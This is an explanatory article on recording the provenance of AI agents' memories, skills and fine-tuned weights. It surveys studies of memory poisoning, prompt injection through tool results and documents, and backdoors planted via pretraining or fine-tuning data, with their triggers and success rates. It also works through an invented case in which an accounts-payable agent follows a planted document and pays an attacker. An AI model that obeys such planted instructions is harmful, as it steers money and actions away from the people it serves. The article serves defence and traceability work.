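# Provenance tracking for what AI agents learn: recording where memories, skills and fine-tuned weights came from

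## What do AI agents learn, and what does it mean to record where it came from?

Provenance tracking for AI agents means recording, for each thing an agent learns and keeps, which sources it came from, who produced it and by what process. Database researchers and scientists worked on provenance before AI agents existed, because they needed to judge figures that many people had handled. The same need arises with agents because they write much of their own stored knowledge, and because an attacker may have planted some of the documents, web pages and messages they learn from, which is called poisoning.

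An AI agent is a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). A tool is any function the model may call, such as a web search or a bank transfer. The program around the model, usually called the harness, sends the model a prompt, runs the tool call the model returns, adds the result to the prompt and sends it again.

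Nothing in this loop changes the model. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial service for learning skills, points out that every run starts from the same weights and the same prompt, so a success today doesn't improve tomorrow's run. To carry a lesson over, someone has to store it outside the run. A lesson stored this way is a learned artifact, and there are three kinds.

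### Memories, skills and weights

A memory is a stored text or fact that goes back into the agent's prompt in later sessions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a simple form in which the agent writes notes to a file outside its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and reads them back later. When Anthropic's model Claude played Pokémon, its notes held maps of explored regions and running tallies of training steps. A memory can also be one sentence in a database. Zep (2026), a company that sells agent memory, explains its product with the example "Patient has a penicillin allergy".

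A skill holds a procedure, usually in a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, some scripts. The agent at first sees only the skill's name and description, and it loads the full instructions when a task calls for them. In Chalef and colleagues' experiments, one skill learned in a simulated household describes how to cool an item and put it in a receptacle. It has eight steps, most with an expected observation, and a stopping condition. The format is an open standard, so a skill learned in one product can run in another, separated from the traces it was learned from.

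Fine-tuned weights are model parameters that further training has changed, either throughout the model or through a small add-on such as a LoRA adapter. A company might train a model on a thousand support tickets that its agent resolved, so that the next version handles such tickets without notes or instructions. Chalef and colleagues object that this ties the lesson to one model and makes it hard to inspect or undo. The second objection matters more for provenance. An investigator can read a SKILL.md file and look for a suspicious line, but can't inspect a matrix of numbers that way, so with weights they depend far more on knowing what went into the training.

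### From interaction to artifact

An artifact begins with an interaction in which a user asks for something and the agent reads documents and calls tools. The harness logs model turns, tool calls, tool results and the outcome in order, and this log is called a trace. A language model then turns traces or documents into something shorter and reusable, a step called extraction. The system stores the result, and later an agent retrieves it or an operator deploys it.

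A memory can get from observation to prompt in very few steps. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) assumes a set-up in which the agent itself may write an entry whenever it decides that an observation is worth keeping. A search step later picks a few entries and inserts them into the next prompt, and no person has to look at them at any point.

Chalef and colleagues' service puts skills through more checks. When a trace closes, the service stores the reported outcome separately from the strength of the evidence for it: none, the agent's own report, or an independent check by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system. One language-model role then proposes skills from verified traces, a second checks the proposals against the evidence, and ordinary code checks both. Agents can find a new skill only after scans and an admission decision.

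For fine-tuned weights, extraction means choosing and formatting training examples, then training on them. Once the weights are deployed, the model uses them in every call, so there is no retrieval step where a filter could block a single bad lesson.

An agent that uses a skill also leaves a new trace, which can serve as evidence for the skill's next version. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) gives a physical example of this kind of feedback in a metal 3D-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses the control setting for each layer, and each choice informs the next, so an early wrong choice can affect the rest of the part.

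### Entities, activities and agents

The common vocabulary for such histories is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds every record from three types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a dataset. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An *agent*, such as a person or program, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Named relations record which entities an activity used or generated and which agent was responsible.

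W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who spots what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. Using the provenance record, she can trace the chart back to the step that drew it, then to the figures grouped by region, and then to the step that grouped them using a government dataset and a list of regions. The record also names Derek, who worked on both steps for a chart company. Betty still has to find the mistake herself, but she knows which steps and data to check and whom to ask.

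In PROV diagrams, arrows point from later things to earlier ones. A lineage graph shows the same history with the arrows reversed, from each source to whatever came from it. The graph has no cycles, even though agents work in loops, because PROV treats every revision as a new entity. For example, version two of a skill is a separate entity that descends from version one.

PROV uses "agent" for people and organisations as well as software. Souza and colleagues make the AI agent a subclass of PROV's agent type. They represent prompts and responses as entities, and each call to a model as an activity. This puts an AI agent's trace in the same graph as the sensors, simulations and files around it, and a user can follow a bad output back through the prompt that preceded it.

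The W3C's PROV standard distinguishes using a source from deriving something from it, a distinction that is central for language models. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. PROV does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place. An agent's harness can log that a document was in the prompt when the model wrote a memory, but this does not show whether the document influenced the memory.

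### Why-provenance and where-provenance

In databases, that question has an exact answer. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys the main definitions of provenance, using a toy travel portal as an example. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour includes BayTours in its results.

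*Why-provenance* identifies the source records that account for an output row. A set of input records sufficient to put that row in the result is called a witness. BayTours has one row in the agency table, t1, and two boat tours in the other table, t5 and t6. Either tour, together with t1, is enough to put BayTours in the result, so the why-provenance is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}. BayTours stays in the result if only t5 is deleted, but drops out if both tours are.

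*Where-provenance* identifies the exact cells from which the query copied a value. For example, the phone number in the BayTours row came from the phone column of t1. The output value must equal the source value, since the query only copied it.

Even here, finding where a value came from can require knowing the procedure as well as the inputs and outputs. Cheney and colleagues show two queries that always return the same rows, but one takes the agency's name from the first table and the other takes it from the second, so the name's where-provenance differs.

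Neither definition works when a language model does the extraction. Zep's penicillin sentence drew on an export from a health-record system, a laboratory report and a remark the patient typed into an intake chat. Its wording matches none of them, so there is no copied cell for where-provenance to identify. Why-provenance fails because it needs fixed rules, like those of a query, from which software can compute the witnesses. A model given three sources may have drawn on any subset of them, and there is no rule for determining which. One could remove sources and rerun the extraction, but *n* sources have 2ⁿ subsets, and the model may word its answer differently each time.

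Zep adds that stored facts keep changing after extraction. For example, the entries for "J. Smith" and "John Smith" may merge when the names turn out to refer to one person, or new data may invalidate an old fact. A single source field on each fact cannot track these changes, so Zep keeps the raw sources verbatim and links each fact to a set of them as it builds the memory. This record is coarser than the database definitions provide, because it points to whole messages or document chunks rather than the words that mattered.

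### Origin, cause and truth

The gap between a logged source and an actual influence is the gap between provenance and attribution. Provenance is a record made at the time. Attribution is an estimate, made afterwards, of which sources caused a given output or behaviour. (W3C uses "attribution" for something else, the assignment of responsibility to an agent.)

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, draws much the same distinction, based on how each edge in a graph came to exist. The harness emits some edges during the run, such as one showing that a tool call produced a certain result. A model or a person infers others later. These include any claim that a step depended on a particular input, because such a claim is about what would have happened without that input. The agent itself declares still others, for example by citing a source in its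 answer. The survey rates these the weakest, which is reasonable because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

Real systems mix observations and estimates. In Ouyang and Hou's design, each memory entry lists its parent entries and a weight for how strongly each parent influenced it. An attribution algorithm produces the weights, so they are still estimates even if they are stored promptly and signed.

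Systems of this kind often use hashes and digital signatures. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file or record that changes if any byte changes, so a stored hash identifies which version of a document the agent read. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given record, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Ouyang and Hou include hashes of the original source and the prompt in each memory entry, then sign the entry with the key of the user, agent or tool that wrote it. They also add each record to a Merkle log, an append-only list that makes later changes detectable.

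Recording where content came from does not make it true. Chalef and colleagues say their service authenticates where a verification result came from but does not prove the result correct. *The PROV Data Model*, in the prov documentation, describes a provenance record as someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. A record of origin does help people weigh a claim. If the link to the source still exists, a doctor can give an allergy recorded in a clinician's notes different weight from one that a patient mentioned in passing.

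### A poisoned payment, step by step

An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. A company uses an accounts-payable agent to read suppliers' paperwork and pay their invoices. It receives a document that appears to come from Harlow Paper, a regular supplier, but was written by an attacker. The document gives new payment details for Harlow, with a bank account ending in 4471 that belongs to the attacker.

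The agent reads the document alongside a genuine purchase order and stores a summary: pay Harlow's approved orders to the account ending 4471. Over the following weeks, it retrieves the summary three times and pays three invoices. The bank's tool confirms each transfer, so all three traces are recorded as successes. A compiler turns the traces into a payment skill. Later, the company fine-tunes the agent's model on the same traces.

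| Node | What it is | Direct sources | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor document | File with the attacker's account number | None on record | The attacker, posing as Harlow |
| Purchase order | Genuine order for paper | None on record | The company |
| Intake trace | Log of the session in which the agent read both | Vendor document, purchase order | The harness |
| Summary | Memory with the new payment details | Intake trace | The agent |
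| Payment traces 1–3 | Logs of three successful payments | Summary | The harness |
| Payment skill | SKILL.md procedure for paying Harlow | Payment traces 1–3 | The skill compiler |
| Base model | Weights before fine-tuning | None on record | The model's developer |
| Tuned weights | LoRA adapter for the base model | Payment traces 1–3, base model | The company's training job |

In a lineage graph, the vendor document and the purchase order each have an edge to the intake trace, and the intake trace has an edge to the summary. The summary has an edge to each of the three payment traces. Each payment trace has edges to the payment skill and the tuned weights. The base model also has an edge to the tuned weights.

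Every path from the attacker to the skill or the weights runs through the summary, which is also where the trail is easiest to lose. The agent wrote the summary in its own words and signed it with its own key, so the signature is valid. Ouyang and Hou single this out as the hard case for signature-based defences, because a summary of poisoned material is as authentic as a summary of honest material. Losing an untrusted origin this way is usually called laundering. If the summary's record includes the edge back to the intake trace, an investigator can trace the payment skill to the vendor document in four steps. If the record includes only the author, the investigator can trace the skill no further than the company's own agent.

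The skill would at least contain an account number that the investigator could search for, but the tuned weights might not. They could contain a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Here the trigger would be Harlow's name. The model would pay every other supplier correctly, so a test that left out Harlow would not reveal the backdoor.

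## How does one poisoned source reach memories, skills and weights?

In the Harlow example, the attacker wrote one document and the company's agent carried out the remaining steps. The first experiments on poisoned agent memory assumed a much stronger attacker, who could write to the memory store directly. Later experiments removed that access, and eventually the agent only had to read a malicious web page for the attack to work. This matters for provenance because the agent itself now writes the bad entry.

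### From planted records to planted reading

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker can insert a few records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, perhaps because a third party hosts it. Each record paired a request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. When a user's request contained the trigger, the agent's search returned planted records 82% of the time, and 63% of attacks succeeded end to end, though the abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and performance on other requests fell by less than 1%.

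*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The questions lead the agent into false reasoning, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent saves the exchange as a past case, then imitates it when someone asks about the first patient. Across agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, 98.2% of the attempts to get bad records into memory succeeded, as did 76.8% of the attacks. The method assumes that all users share one memory. The agent writes every bad record itself, so a useful provenance record must also include whose session produced it.

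In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) poisoned an agent's memory using only a document that the agent would read. The document described past tasks that had never happened, labelled them as validated successes, and recommended shortcuts such as skipping data checks. The agent ran code that it found in documentation, and this code built the memory store. Only 10 of the store's 110 records were bad, but they accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals across 12 ordinary requests. Srivastava and He didn't measure how often the agent followed the bad advice it retrieved. The agent didn't record where its memories came from, and an invented success looked the same as a real one.

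Ouyang and Hou describe a harder variant in which the attacker plants only ingredients in sources the agent reads, and the agent combines them into a harmful summary, so the bad instruction itself never enters memory from outside. An investigator would then need a list of everything in the prompt, since the source that most resembles the summary may be only one of several that contributed to it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, count four channels through which content is written to memory, and a log that covers only one would miss the other three.

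### Surviving from session to session

Planted text also has to last in the agent's memory. Some agents keep only a sliding window of recent history and drop the oldest text. Others keep everything but retrieve only entries that resemble the current request. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) split the attack into an infection phase, when the agent stores the text, and a trigger phase, when the text affects a later, unrelated task. Against agents with a sliding window, they used text that sends the agent back to the attacker's page, so the agent keeps reading and storing it. This text was still in the window after more than 20 further rounds, whereas ordinary injected instructions disappeared once the window filled.

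Summarising reduced the attack's success but did not stop it. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the agent stored its raw history, compared with about 3% to 15% when it stored reflections or refined lessons. Poison that survives summarising is harder to trace, however, because it may now read like a rule the agent worked out for itself.

### Counting poison in five memory systems

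Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single piece of poison through five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM keeps linked notes.
- Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relations.
- Letta keeps a core block that is always in the prompt, plus searchable archives.
- Mem0 extracts short facts.
- Memora links facts to the episodes they came from.

The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In 93 of them, all the tasks are in one domain. Another 31 mix domains and have up to 60 tasks, and the last 31 repeat these mixed sequences after about 48 ordinary conversations have filled the memory. The poison appears once, at the end of one tool result, usually in the first task. In banking, for example, it is meant to make the agent send $10 to a particular account.

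After that session, a language model judge searches the store for the poison. It labels the result exact, transformed (reworded with the meaning intact), fragmented (only part of the meaning) or not observed. The first three count as insertion. Before each later task, the judge applies the same test to whatever the memory system returns, and a single match counts as a retrieval. The benchmark then checks the actions and final answer to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

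The table shows results for the single-domain sequences with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain poison text and the second is for a text that another model had tuned to that memory system in a separate practice environment.

| Memory system | Runs where poison entered memory | Later tasks where it was retrieved | Later tasks where the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success |
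|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

Four of the systems nearly always stored the poison. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because its extraction step dropped some of it. The systems did not always retrieve the poison they stored. In one Graphiti run, the store held the poison word for word, but the search returned only relation facts, which left it out. In a Memora run, the search results were clean, but one harmless fact linked to the poisoned episode. The system added that episode to the prompt, so a log of search results alone would have missed the poison.

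Agents also did not always obey the poison they retrieved. With the plain text, the attack succeeded in at most about a quarter of the tasks where the agent retrieved the poison. Tuning the text raised this share from 24% to 64% for Letta. The tuned text could also do more harm later than when the agent first read it. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in 19% of the sessions where it first read the tuned text, but in 44% of later tasks. Normal behaviour just after reading a document is therefore weak evidence that the document was safe.

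Results also varied by model when the researchers reused the tuned texts on GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. With GPT-5.4 mini, the attack succeeded in 49% of later tasks on Memora but only 0.3% on Graphiti, even though Graphiti retrieved the poison in 38% of them. These comparisons are between whole products that return different amounts of text, so they don't show which design feature caused the difference.

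A fuller memory made the attack less effective. In mixed-domain sequences that began after the 48 or so ordinary conversations, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But a low rate per task adds up over a long run, and 45% of the Memora runs had at least one success.

### Persistence and propagation

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish two ways that poison can turn up in a later session. They compare the store before and after the session where the poison arrived, and the poisoned entries which that session created or changed are the originals. *Persistence* is when a later search returns an original, and *propagation* is when it returns a poisoned entry that a later session created or rewrote.

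The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the log it saves after each session, so the system can't multiply old entries just by saving them again. A poisoned memory can spread only through something the agent says or does. For example, the agent might retrieve an instruction to pay a certain account, pay it, and store a note of the payment. In a later session, the agent could treat that note as a precedent.

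The poison propagated in all five systems. With the plain text, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later entries, depending on the system. With the tuned text, 37% to 63% did. These tasks usually retrieved the original too.

Deleting the original therefore isn't enough. The researchers did not test deletion, but wherever a search returned both kinds of entry, removing the original would have left poison in the prompt. Deleting it early helps, because an original that no session has retrieved has had little chance to spread. In the Harlow case, an operator who deletes the summary after three payments still has three payment traces, along with any notes the agent made from them. Those notes may not share any wording with the original, so the operator needs a record of which sessions retrieved the summary and what each one wrote to find them.

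### Into skills

A skill compiler works from traces, and traces contain text that outsiders wrote. Chalef and colleagues describe two ways for poison to get through. A tool result or user message may contain an instruction that the compiling model mistakes for part of the procedure. Or the trace may report a success that did not happen, either because the agent misjudged its own work or because a caller vouched for the result without authority. A harmful procedure then looks proven. (Attackers also publish ready-made malicious skills in public registries.)

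To guard against false success, their service requires a tool or outside system to be registered as a verifier before it can confirm a result. A failed attempt and its retry count as one piece of support. Each claim in a trace's summary must also cite an event in the trace, and ordinary code removes any claim it can't match to one.

These checks would probably not stop the Harlow attack. The agent really did read the document containing the planted bank details, so a claim about them can cite that event. The bank's confirmations are independent and true, but they show only that the money moved, and the attacker had changed the payee. The three payments are separate tasks rather than retries, so they would count as three pieces of support. The service includes its evidence markers in the version for human reviewers but not in the copy that agents load, so an agent following the skill would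 not see where the account number came from.

### Into weights

Fine-tuning on the same traces carries the poison into the model without first creating an entry that someone could read. *BadAgent* (2024) showed that a backdoor planted through fine-tuning data could survive further fine-tuning on trustworthy data. Whether an attacker could realistically plant one depends on how many bad examples it takes.

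Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise a model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

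The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The study has two main limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

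Two later studies tested backdoors that make an agent act. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned models on agent conversations, some of which contained an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor met that standard with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples were nearly half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000, and adding clean examples didn't prevent it. (Clean data in fact helped to hide the backdoor, because without enough of it the model also misfired on ordinary requests.)

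By that measure, Harlow's three payment traces are far too few to install a reliable backdoor. But the company's agent produces another poisoned trace each time it pays the wrong account. If it keeps doing so, the agent itself could produce enough traces for a reliable backdoor before the next round of fine-tuning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When a certain company name appeared in a file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test requests. The rate was 52% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Scores on ordinary tasks did not reveal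 the backdoor.

That dose was far larger than 250 documents. When they cut it to 2,500 documents and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. So the result from Souly and colleagues doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to make a finished agent run an attacker's commands. But a company can still fine-tune on clean traces and deploy a backdoor inherited from its base model. The Harlow table lists no sources for the base model, so a search through the company's own lineage graph would stop there.

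## What has to be recorded between an interaction and a deployed memory or skill?

An investigator can follow a lineage graph only along edges that software recorded. The software has to record them while it makes the artifact, because the evidence soon disappears. Web pages change, operators edit the prompts that extract memories, and the harness discards the agent's context at the end of a session.

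### What each step has to write down

Wang and colleagues say a memory system should store with every write the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, the operation that transformed it, a confidence level and the update history. They also want the store to separate raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions, since a fact copied from a document and a guess about a user can look alike. Tracing poison also requires a hash of the source and a way to identify the extraction prompt, as in Ouyang and Hou's design.

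Recording starts when the agent reads something. The harness should log the source's name or address, a hash of the exact content, the time, and the person or account that supplied the content. The address alone isn't enough, because an attacker can show the agent one page and the investigator another. Comparing hashes reveals the swap, but nobody can recover a document from its hash, so the operator also has to keep a copy.

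At extraction, the record should include the model, the version of the extraction prompt, and a list of everything else in the model's context. An operator who discovers a faulty prompt can then use the version to find every entry it produced. The model should also cite the specific events behind each claim. Citations are quicker to read than the full list of inputs, but they can't replace it because they are only the model's own account of what it used.

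The result of each check on the new artifact should be recorded, along with the name and version of whatever ran it. "Passed" means little without knowing what was checked, because a scanner that looks for passwords won't detect a false account number. The store then gives the artifact a version number, and any later edit should produce a new version that points to the old one.

Recording continues after the artifact is finished. Each time an agent retrieves a memory or loads a skill, the harness should log which version the agent received, in which trace, and how the task ended. These entries have to be stored separately from the artifact's own record, because adding to that record would change its hash.

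For the invented Harlow example, the records of the summary and the skill could look like this:

| Field | Summary | Payment skill |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Memory M-17, version 1 | Skill S-4, version 1 |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 | 2 April, 02:00 |
| Author | The agent, in a session that an accounts clerk started | The skill compiler, on its nightly run |
| Direct sources | Intake trace, with its hash | Payment traces 1–3, with a hash of each |
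| Extraction | Agent's model, memory prompt version 5 | Compiler's model, compiler prompt version 12 |
| Cited events | Reading the vendor document; reading the purchase order | In each trace: retrieving M-17, the transfer, the bank's confirmation |
| Checks passed | None | Bank confirmed all three transfers; content scan; automatic admission |
| Later uses | Retrieved in payment traces 1–3 | Loaded for payments 4–9 |

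The intake trace holds the name and hash of the vendor document. An investigator can therefore go from the skill to the retrieval of M-17, then to the session that wrote M-17, and then to the attacker's file. Neither record marks the file as false, but the table shows that the summary passed no checks.

### How Zep compiles a cited skill

Zep Agent Skills, a service that Chalef and colleagues described in November 2026, records most of this for skills. Their paper describes the design in detail, but it is not an independent test because the service's developers wrote it.

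The service sets the verification strength of a trace's outcome based on who vouches for it, and ignores any strength the caller states. An agent can only supply a self-report. The register of verifiers limits the strengths that each tool or outside system may assert, and a person needs permission to verify outcomes. If two verifications of a trace conflict, the service won't automatically admit skills from that trace.

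Companies can also import traces from other logging platforms, with those platforms' scores attached. A person sets the score that counts as success and may register the import as an independent verifier. With a badly chosen threshold, a whole batch of doubtful results could therefore count as strong evidence.

Compilation works on one kind of task at a time. The service counts support in *attempt families*, each made up of a first try and its retries. A language model in the role of Reflector reads the existing skills, trace summaries and the events themselves. It can propose a new skill, change part of an old one, merge related skills, report a conflict or change nothing.

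Every claim in a proposal has to cite events, as in a trace's summary. Only independently verified successes can support a step in the procedure, but failed attempts can support a warning. The code that matches citations to stored events may correct a misplaced citation when the right event is certain, but it logs the correction and does not change the claim.

The checking role, called the Curator, then marks each claim as supported or unsupported and decides what to do with the proposal. Chalef and colleagues separate the roles because checking a claim is a narrower task than writing a procedure and separate verdicts leave an audit record. Each run also lists the traces it read and those it left out, so a reviewer can tell whether the compiler considered a piece of evidence and found it unhelpful, or never saw it.

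The Reflector replaces names and identifiers with placeholders, and scanners reject drafts that still contain the originals. In the Harlow case, this would probably remove the account number ending in 4471 from the skill. An agent following the skill would then look up the supplier's stored payment details and get them from the poisoned summary. The investigator would find nothing by searching the skill for the account number, and would need the cited events to trace the skill back to the summary.

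The service stores each skill as a structured record, with separate fields for when to use it, its steps, the expected observations and when to stop. A plain SKILL.md file can't hold access rules, links to evidence or a version history. From the record, the service produces two texts: a full version for reviewers, which marks the evidence for each cited field, and a SKILL.md for agents, which omits those markers. Each admitted change creates a version that nobody can alter, and restoring an old version creates a new one.

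Leaving the citations out of SKILL.md keeps the agent's prompt short, but a copy of the file in another product no longer has its evidence attached. The paper also describes no field for the model or prompt version that produced a skill, even though the Reflector and Curator may run on different models. An operator would need both the model and the prompt version to find the skills that a faulty compiler update had affected.

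By default, the service admits every candidate that passes its checks, without human review. A company can require approval for all skills, or only for those that use certain tools, such as a bank transfer. This approval must come from a logged-in person, not from a program using an access key.

A claim can be false even when its citation shows that a recorded event supports it, as with Harlow's bank details. It can also be true in one case and wrong in the next. Chalef and colleagues report an example of this from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. One variant of a task used the rule "liked and downloaded", and another used "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of the rules, and in two of the nine test conditions agents did worse on that group of tasks with the skills than without them.

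Lyon's *From Agent Memory to Portable Skills* describes a similar service from the database company Neo4j that relies less on the language model. Ordinary code works out the steps and their order from recorded tool calls, and the model writes only the claims and step descriptions. The service drops any claim without a source, then checks the remaining references against the stored graph. It withholds any skill whose grounding score doesn't clear 0.9, and a person has to approve every skill before release.

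The SKILL.md has provenance metadata in its header, so part of the record stays with the file. After publication, the service also checks whether the tool calls behind each step still have the expected status. If one step has gone wrong and its evidence can be updated, the service repairs only that step and issues a patch version. Lyon, a product manager at Neo4j, gives no figures for how often these checks catch a bad skill.

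### What later uses do to a skill's rank

Zep also uses the record of later uses to rank skills in search results. Retrieving a skill doesn't prove that the agent followed it, so the harness records a use separately and links the skill's version to the trace of the task. A use counts as a trial if the agent followed the skill at least in part and an independent verifier confirmed success or failure. The search weight *w* is

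w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where *n* is the number of attempt families that support the skill, *t* is the number of trials and *s* is the number of successful ones. The constant *k* sets how many trials the starting estimate is worth. Search multiplies this weight by how well the skill's description matches the request.

Suppose *k* is 4. The Harlow skill has three supporting families, so it starts at 3/4, or 0.75, while a skill with only one would start at 0.5. The agent then uses it for six more payments, all of which the bank confirms. The weight rises to (4 × 0.75 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.9, so the successful thefts move the skill up the search results. Two verified failures after that would only return it to its starting weight, 9/12 or 0.75.

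The service also calculates the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, as a more cautious estimate. After six successes in six trials, it is about 0.61. A skill counts as "established" once this lower bound reaches a set threshold.

### What the benchmarks measured

To test whether compiled skills help, Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt tasks in simulated banking support, app use and office administration, and the service compiled skills from the model's verified successes. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at several levels of reasoning effort. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

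Most of the gain came from repeating what the strong model had already solved. The cheaper models gained 17 points on average on the banking tasks that the strong model had passed in all four attempts. They gained 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, on the tasks it had never passed.

The clearest evidence of transfer to new tasks comes from a smaller experiment in a simulated household, since the main experiments weren't designed to test it. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own runs and was then tested in rooms it hadn't seen. When every prompt included the same worked example, learning raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the example matched the type of task, the rate rose from 74.6% to 82.8%.

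These results suggest that skills can still be useful when the rules about evidence are strict. They don't show that the rules stop poisoning, since none of the paper's six research questions involves an attacker. The researchers also didn't test whether someone could use the citations to find the source of a bad skill.

### Lineage for single facts

Zep's memory product keeps a similar record for individual facts. It calls each stored raw source an episode, and every fact has a list of the episodes that produced, confirmed or contradicted it.

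When two entries turn out to describe the same person, the merged entry keeps the episodes from both, because dropping either set would leave some facts with no path to their source. A contradicted fact stays in the store, along with the time it stopped being true and the episode that contradicted it. (The same lists determine which facts go when an operator deletes a source.)

An operator can tag an episode when it arrives, for example as "verified", and anyone who queries a fact can then see the tags of all its episodes. If the tags differ, the application needs a rule for whether to use the fact. In Zep's example, an allergy warning should appear if any of its sources is verified, or even if none is, because missing a real allergy is the worse mistake. A note that a patient has consented to a procedure should count only if every source is verified.

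The Harlow summary has two sources, the genuine purchase order and the attacker's document. If the company had tagged only the purchase order as verified, a rule requiring at least one verified source would let the new bank details through, while a rule requiring every source to be verified would block the payment.

Other memory systems tend to offer less. Wang and colleagues rate how seven of them handle writes, finding an explicit, documented mechanism in MemGPT, Mem0 and A-MEM and giving partial marks to Generative Agents, Reflexion, MemoryBank and LongMem. But a documented way to write an entry doesn't guarantee that the entry names its source. They conclude that the memory systems they reviewed mainly aim for recall, personalisation, efficiency or coherence, with limited support for tracing origins.

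None of the seven gets the top rating for handling conflicting memories or for checking a memory against its evidence. Security tools that monitor the agent from outside the memory system are rated higher. They track how a memory influences the current run, but their findings don't last beyond the session, so they can't serve as the memory's history.

### When the framework inserts a memory

Even a complete record of how a memory was made is of little use without a record of when agents read it. Some agents read memories by calling a tool, and the harness logs the call. In other products, the framework searches the memory store and inserts the results into the prompt before the model runs. If the framework doesn't log that step, the trace shows the agent's action but doesn't link it to the memory that influenced it.

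Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured the difference. In the basic attack, a planted document leads the agent to save a false rule, such as an instruction to copy an outside auditor on certain emails. In a later session, the agent follows the rule and emails the attacker. Leong checked whether a logged memory lookup came before the email or, in a second version of the attack, before a shared document.

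When the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged memory tool, a lookup preceded all 289 successful attacks. Leong acknowledges that this is nearly true by definition, since the agent has to obtain the address before using it. The 289 attacks also came from only 87 distinct scenarios. None of the separate experiments had enough variety to rule out exceptions in more than 10% of cases, the standard Leong had set in advance.

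The pattern disappeared when the framework, rather than the model, did the lookup. When GPT-4.1 called the memory tool itself, 39 of 60 attacks succeeded, and a detector trained on tool logs flagged all 39. When a search component inserted the planted rule into the prompt, 57 of 60 attacks succeeded, and the detector could not flag any of them because the search left no tool call in the log.

In the Harlow case, if the insertion were not logged, there would be no edges from the summary to the three payment traces. Each trace would show a transfer to the account ending 4471, but not where the number came from. An investigator could trace the skill and the tuned weights back to those payments, but not to the vendor document.

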